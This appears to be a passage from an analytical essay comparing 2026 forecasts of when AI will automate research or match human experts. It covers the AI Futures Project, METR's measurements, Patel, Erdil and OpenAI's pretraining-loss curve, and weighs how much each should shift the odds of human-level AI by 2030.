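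The panel didn't commit to any one route, and its members gain little from a particular answer. It also made a forecast that people could check quickly. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time on METR's tests took people 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

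The panel allowed eight months for a rise that mostly happened in three weeks. One miss on one benchmark is weak evidence about 2050, but earlier forecasters made the same mistake about measured tasks. The panel also answered before AI solved several famous mathematical problems in the autumn, so its predicted dates may already be outdated.

### The forecasters behind "AI 2027"

In 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses all humans. The project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. All the forecasters who signed it think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters give a 35–65% chance that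 AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They explain their reasoning unusually openly, so readers can redo some of it. An August post by the same group, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, tried to date an earlier milestone, the point where a company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. The simplest version used three estimates from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters:

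1. AI makes programmers at the leading companies 2 times as fast, so the extra speed is 1.
2. The extra speed doubles every 5 months.
3. The milestone corresponds to a speed of 20 times, so the extra speed has to reach 19.

Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, which at five months each is 21 months and gives May 2028. The starting value is doubtful, since a METR study found speedups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought its numbers were biased downward. But starting from a speedup of 1.2 times delays the date by only a year. The doubling time matters more, since doubling every 10 months would move the date to early 2030. Kokotajlo based his figure partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees guessed how much AI was helping them, and people are poor judges of this.

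Kokotajlo was struck that this method agreed with two others, which used company revenue and METR's task lengths. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods. They admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

Three months later the dates moved sharply because of a METR report on Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR found that the combined test scores of Anthropic's internal models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or 29 points a year instead of 15. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that about 80% of the extra speed in October 2026 came from AI's own contribution to research. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so by this estimate AI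 was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November. Progress was faster than forecast, so moving the date earlier was reasonable, but such a large miss is also a reason to trust the model's new date less. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi reports that Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher went from about 2030 to 2027. Since that date moved three years in three months, it is uncertain by at least three years.

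To its credit, the group has moved its dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows Kokotajlo and Lifland choosing later dates during 2025 and earlier ones in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. They also grade "AI 2027" against events. In August they judged that reality was moving at 70–90% of the story's pace, and admitted that the story had been wrong about a Chinese national effort and about how prominent AI would be in one public survey. This is the kind of early test that Markram's project lacked, although independent grading would be better.

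The forecasters want governments and companies to pause AI development, and a date of 2027 makes a pause sound urgent. Their forecast also applies only if nobody deliberately slows down, so if companies agree on limits, nobody will be able to say whether it was right.

### Do benchmarks exaggerate?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the trend behind such forecasts. Companies have begun to publish how well AI does on real tasks their own researchers give it. At Google, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the figure is about 16 minutes after adjustments for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates from test scores suggest AI would succeed that often on tasks 33 to 41 times as long.

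The gap makes sense because test designers choose tasks with clear answers. Experts can also finish many benchmark tasks much faster than the general programmers whose times METR uses, perhaps up to ten times as fast.

A fortyfold gap doesn't necessarily mean a long delay. It is a little over five doublings, which would take less than two years if the length of real tasks doubled every four months, as the benchmark's does. Naam's more important claim is that real tasks are lengthening more slowly than the benchmark's. At OpenAI, their length grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. If that continues, the doubling time behind the 2027 date is wrong, which matters far more than an error in the starting point.

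Naam also objects that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from the public version of its report, so outsiders can't check it. Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, two economists he cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. That would weaken the case for 2027, because spending can't keep growing at an increasing rate for long, whereas progress from AI improving AI might.

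### Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040

Earlier in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. On 13 November Patel announced a new view, that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The argument goes like this:

1. In 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.
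2. It did so through persistence and by connecting known ideas, without inventing new fields of mathematics.
3. AI research rewards the same strengths. Companies care whether a method works, and much less whether anyone has a theory of it.
4. AI will therefore soon do AI research as well as the best people, and many years of progress will fit into one.

Patel also cites Anthropic's figures for the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August.

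The third step is plausible, but a computer can check a finished proof quickly, while testing an idea about training may take days on thousands of chips. The fourth step assumes that a better AI researcher can supply abilities that can't be checked against a known answer, such as running a company well. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. The 2030 date depends almost entirely on AI researchers fixing that.

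Patel's change of mind is better evidence than the same date forecast by a lifelong optimist. But Patel's case rests partly on the METR report, so the two aren't independent evidence for a short timeline.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and data. Better AI would use the chips more efficiently, which would produce still better AI, and perhaps ten years of progress would take six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

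This disagreement is easier to test than most because both forecasts cover 2027. Erdil expects that by the end of that year AI will be able to beat any game on the online shop Steam, and robots will do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. If robots are folding laundry at the end of 2027 and AI companies still need their human researchers, Erdil's forecast will have been closer.

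### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported a different trend, in the pretraining loss of the company's models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text before any further training. The text was OpenAI's own computer code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and the model that began solving important open problems in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. On the usual scale, that means the typical probability given to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 47%.

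Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027. He also expects new transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted, for METR, two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one. The date for reaching 0.70 therefore depends almost entirely on a line fitted to less than a year of data.

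OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a little to automation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) similarly argues that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep line is partly a catch-up and should flatten. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured the loss.

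Loss can also stay the same while abilities improve. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, but the two had nearly the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had roughly equal loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply that includes Anthropic's own loss curve, points out that pretraining loss leaves out this stage entirely.

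The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when loss began to fall much faster but broader measures of ability kept to their earlier trends. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized on 5 December that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they benefit from writing at length before answering, which loss doesn't measure.

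The figures are more credible than an advertisement because publishing them gave OpenAI's competitors useful information. They also support Pachocki's proposal that companies limit development by this measure. They are a valuable record of progress in pretraining, but no one can score a forecast of unknown abilities at a given loss.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Verdict at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
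| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company prefers to the best human team | Probably 2027 | Not yet due |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Not yet due |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) | Not yet due |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050 (median, if before 2100) | Not yet due |
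| OpenAI | An avalanche of advances in pretraining | As soon as 2027 | Too vague to score |

### What would justify believing in 2030?

Counting years gave a 5% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2030, or odds of about 1 to 18. To believe this is more likely than not, someone needs evidence at least 18 times as likely if human-level AI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Forecasts alone can't provide evidence that strong, so most of it has to come from measurements and results.

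Suppose that a doubling in the pace of progress is four times as likely if human-level AI is that close as if it is not, and that the autumn's results in mathematics are three times as likely. Both numbers are guesses. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined ratio is 12, which raises a 5% chance to 40%. But they overlap, since faster progress at AI companies is part of the reason for the results in mathematics. If the overlap reduces the combined ratio to 5, the chance is 22%. The estimate would be lower if spending explains the acceleration, and higher if the starting estimate gives recent years more weight.

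Under these assumptions, 2030 is a serious possibility but not the most likely outcome. Someone who stays at 5% because Simon and Minsky were wrong is ignoring new evidence. But moving to 90% would take a likelihood ratio of about 160, and the measurements are far too weak to justify that, since they could mean progress is 1.1 or 2.9 times as fast.

### Ability is not effect

All these dates concern what AI will be able to do. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effect on society more than AI's abilities will. The paper calls AI transformative and takes seriously the prospect of AI improving itself, so it isn't arguing that human-level AI is far away. If an AI designed a promising drug in an afternoon, doctors would still need years to find out whether it helped patients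 live longer.

Gartner's forecast about passwords failed even though the technology to replace them already existed, which supports this distinction. The panel's threshold is also met as soon as a qualifying AI is on sale, though an employer might take years to reorganise around it.

Some effects could come much faster. A criminal who uses AI to break into computers doesn't have to wait for a regulator or retrain a workforce, and an AI company can adopt its own product as soon as it works. So a worker estimating when a job will change needs to add a delay to these dates, but someone defending a bank's computers should assume almost none.
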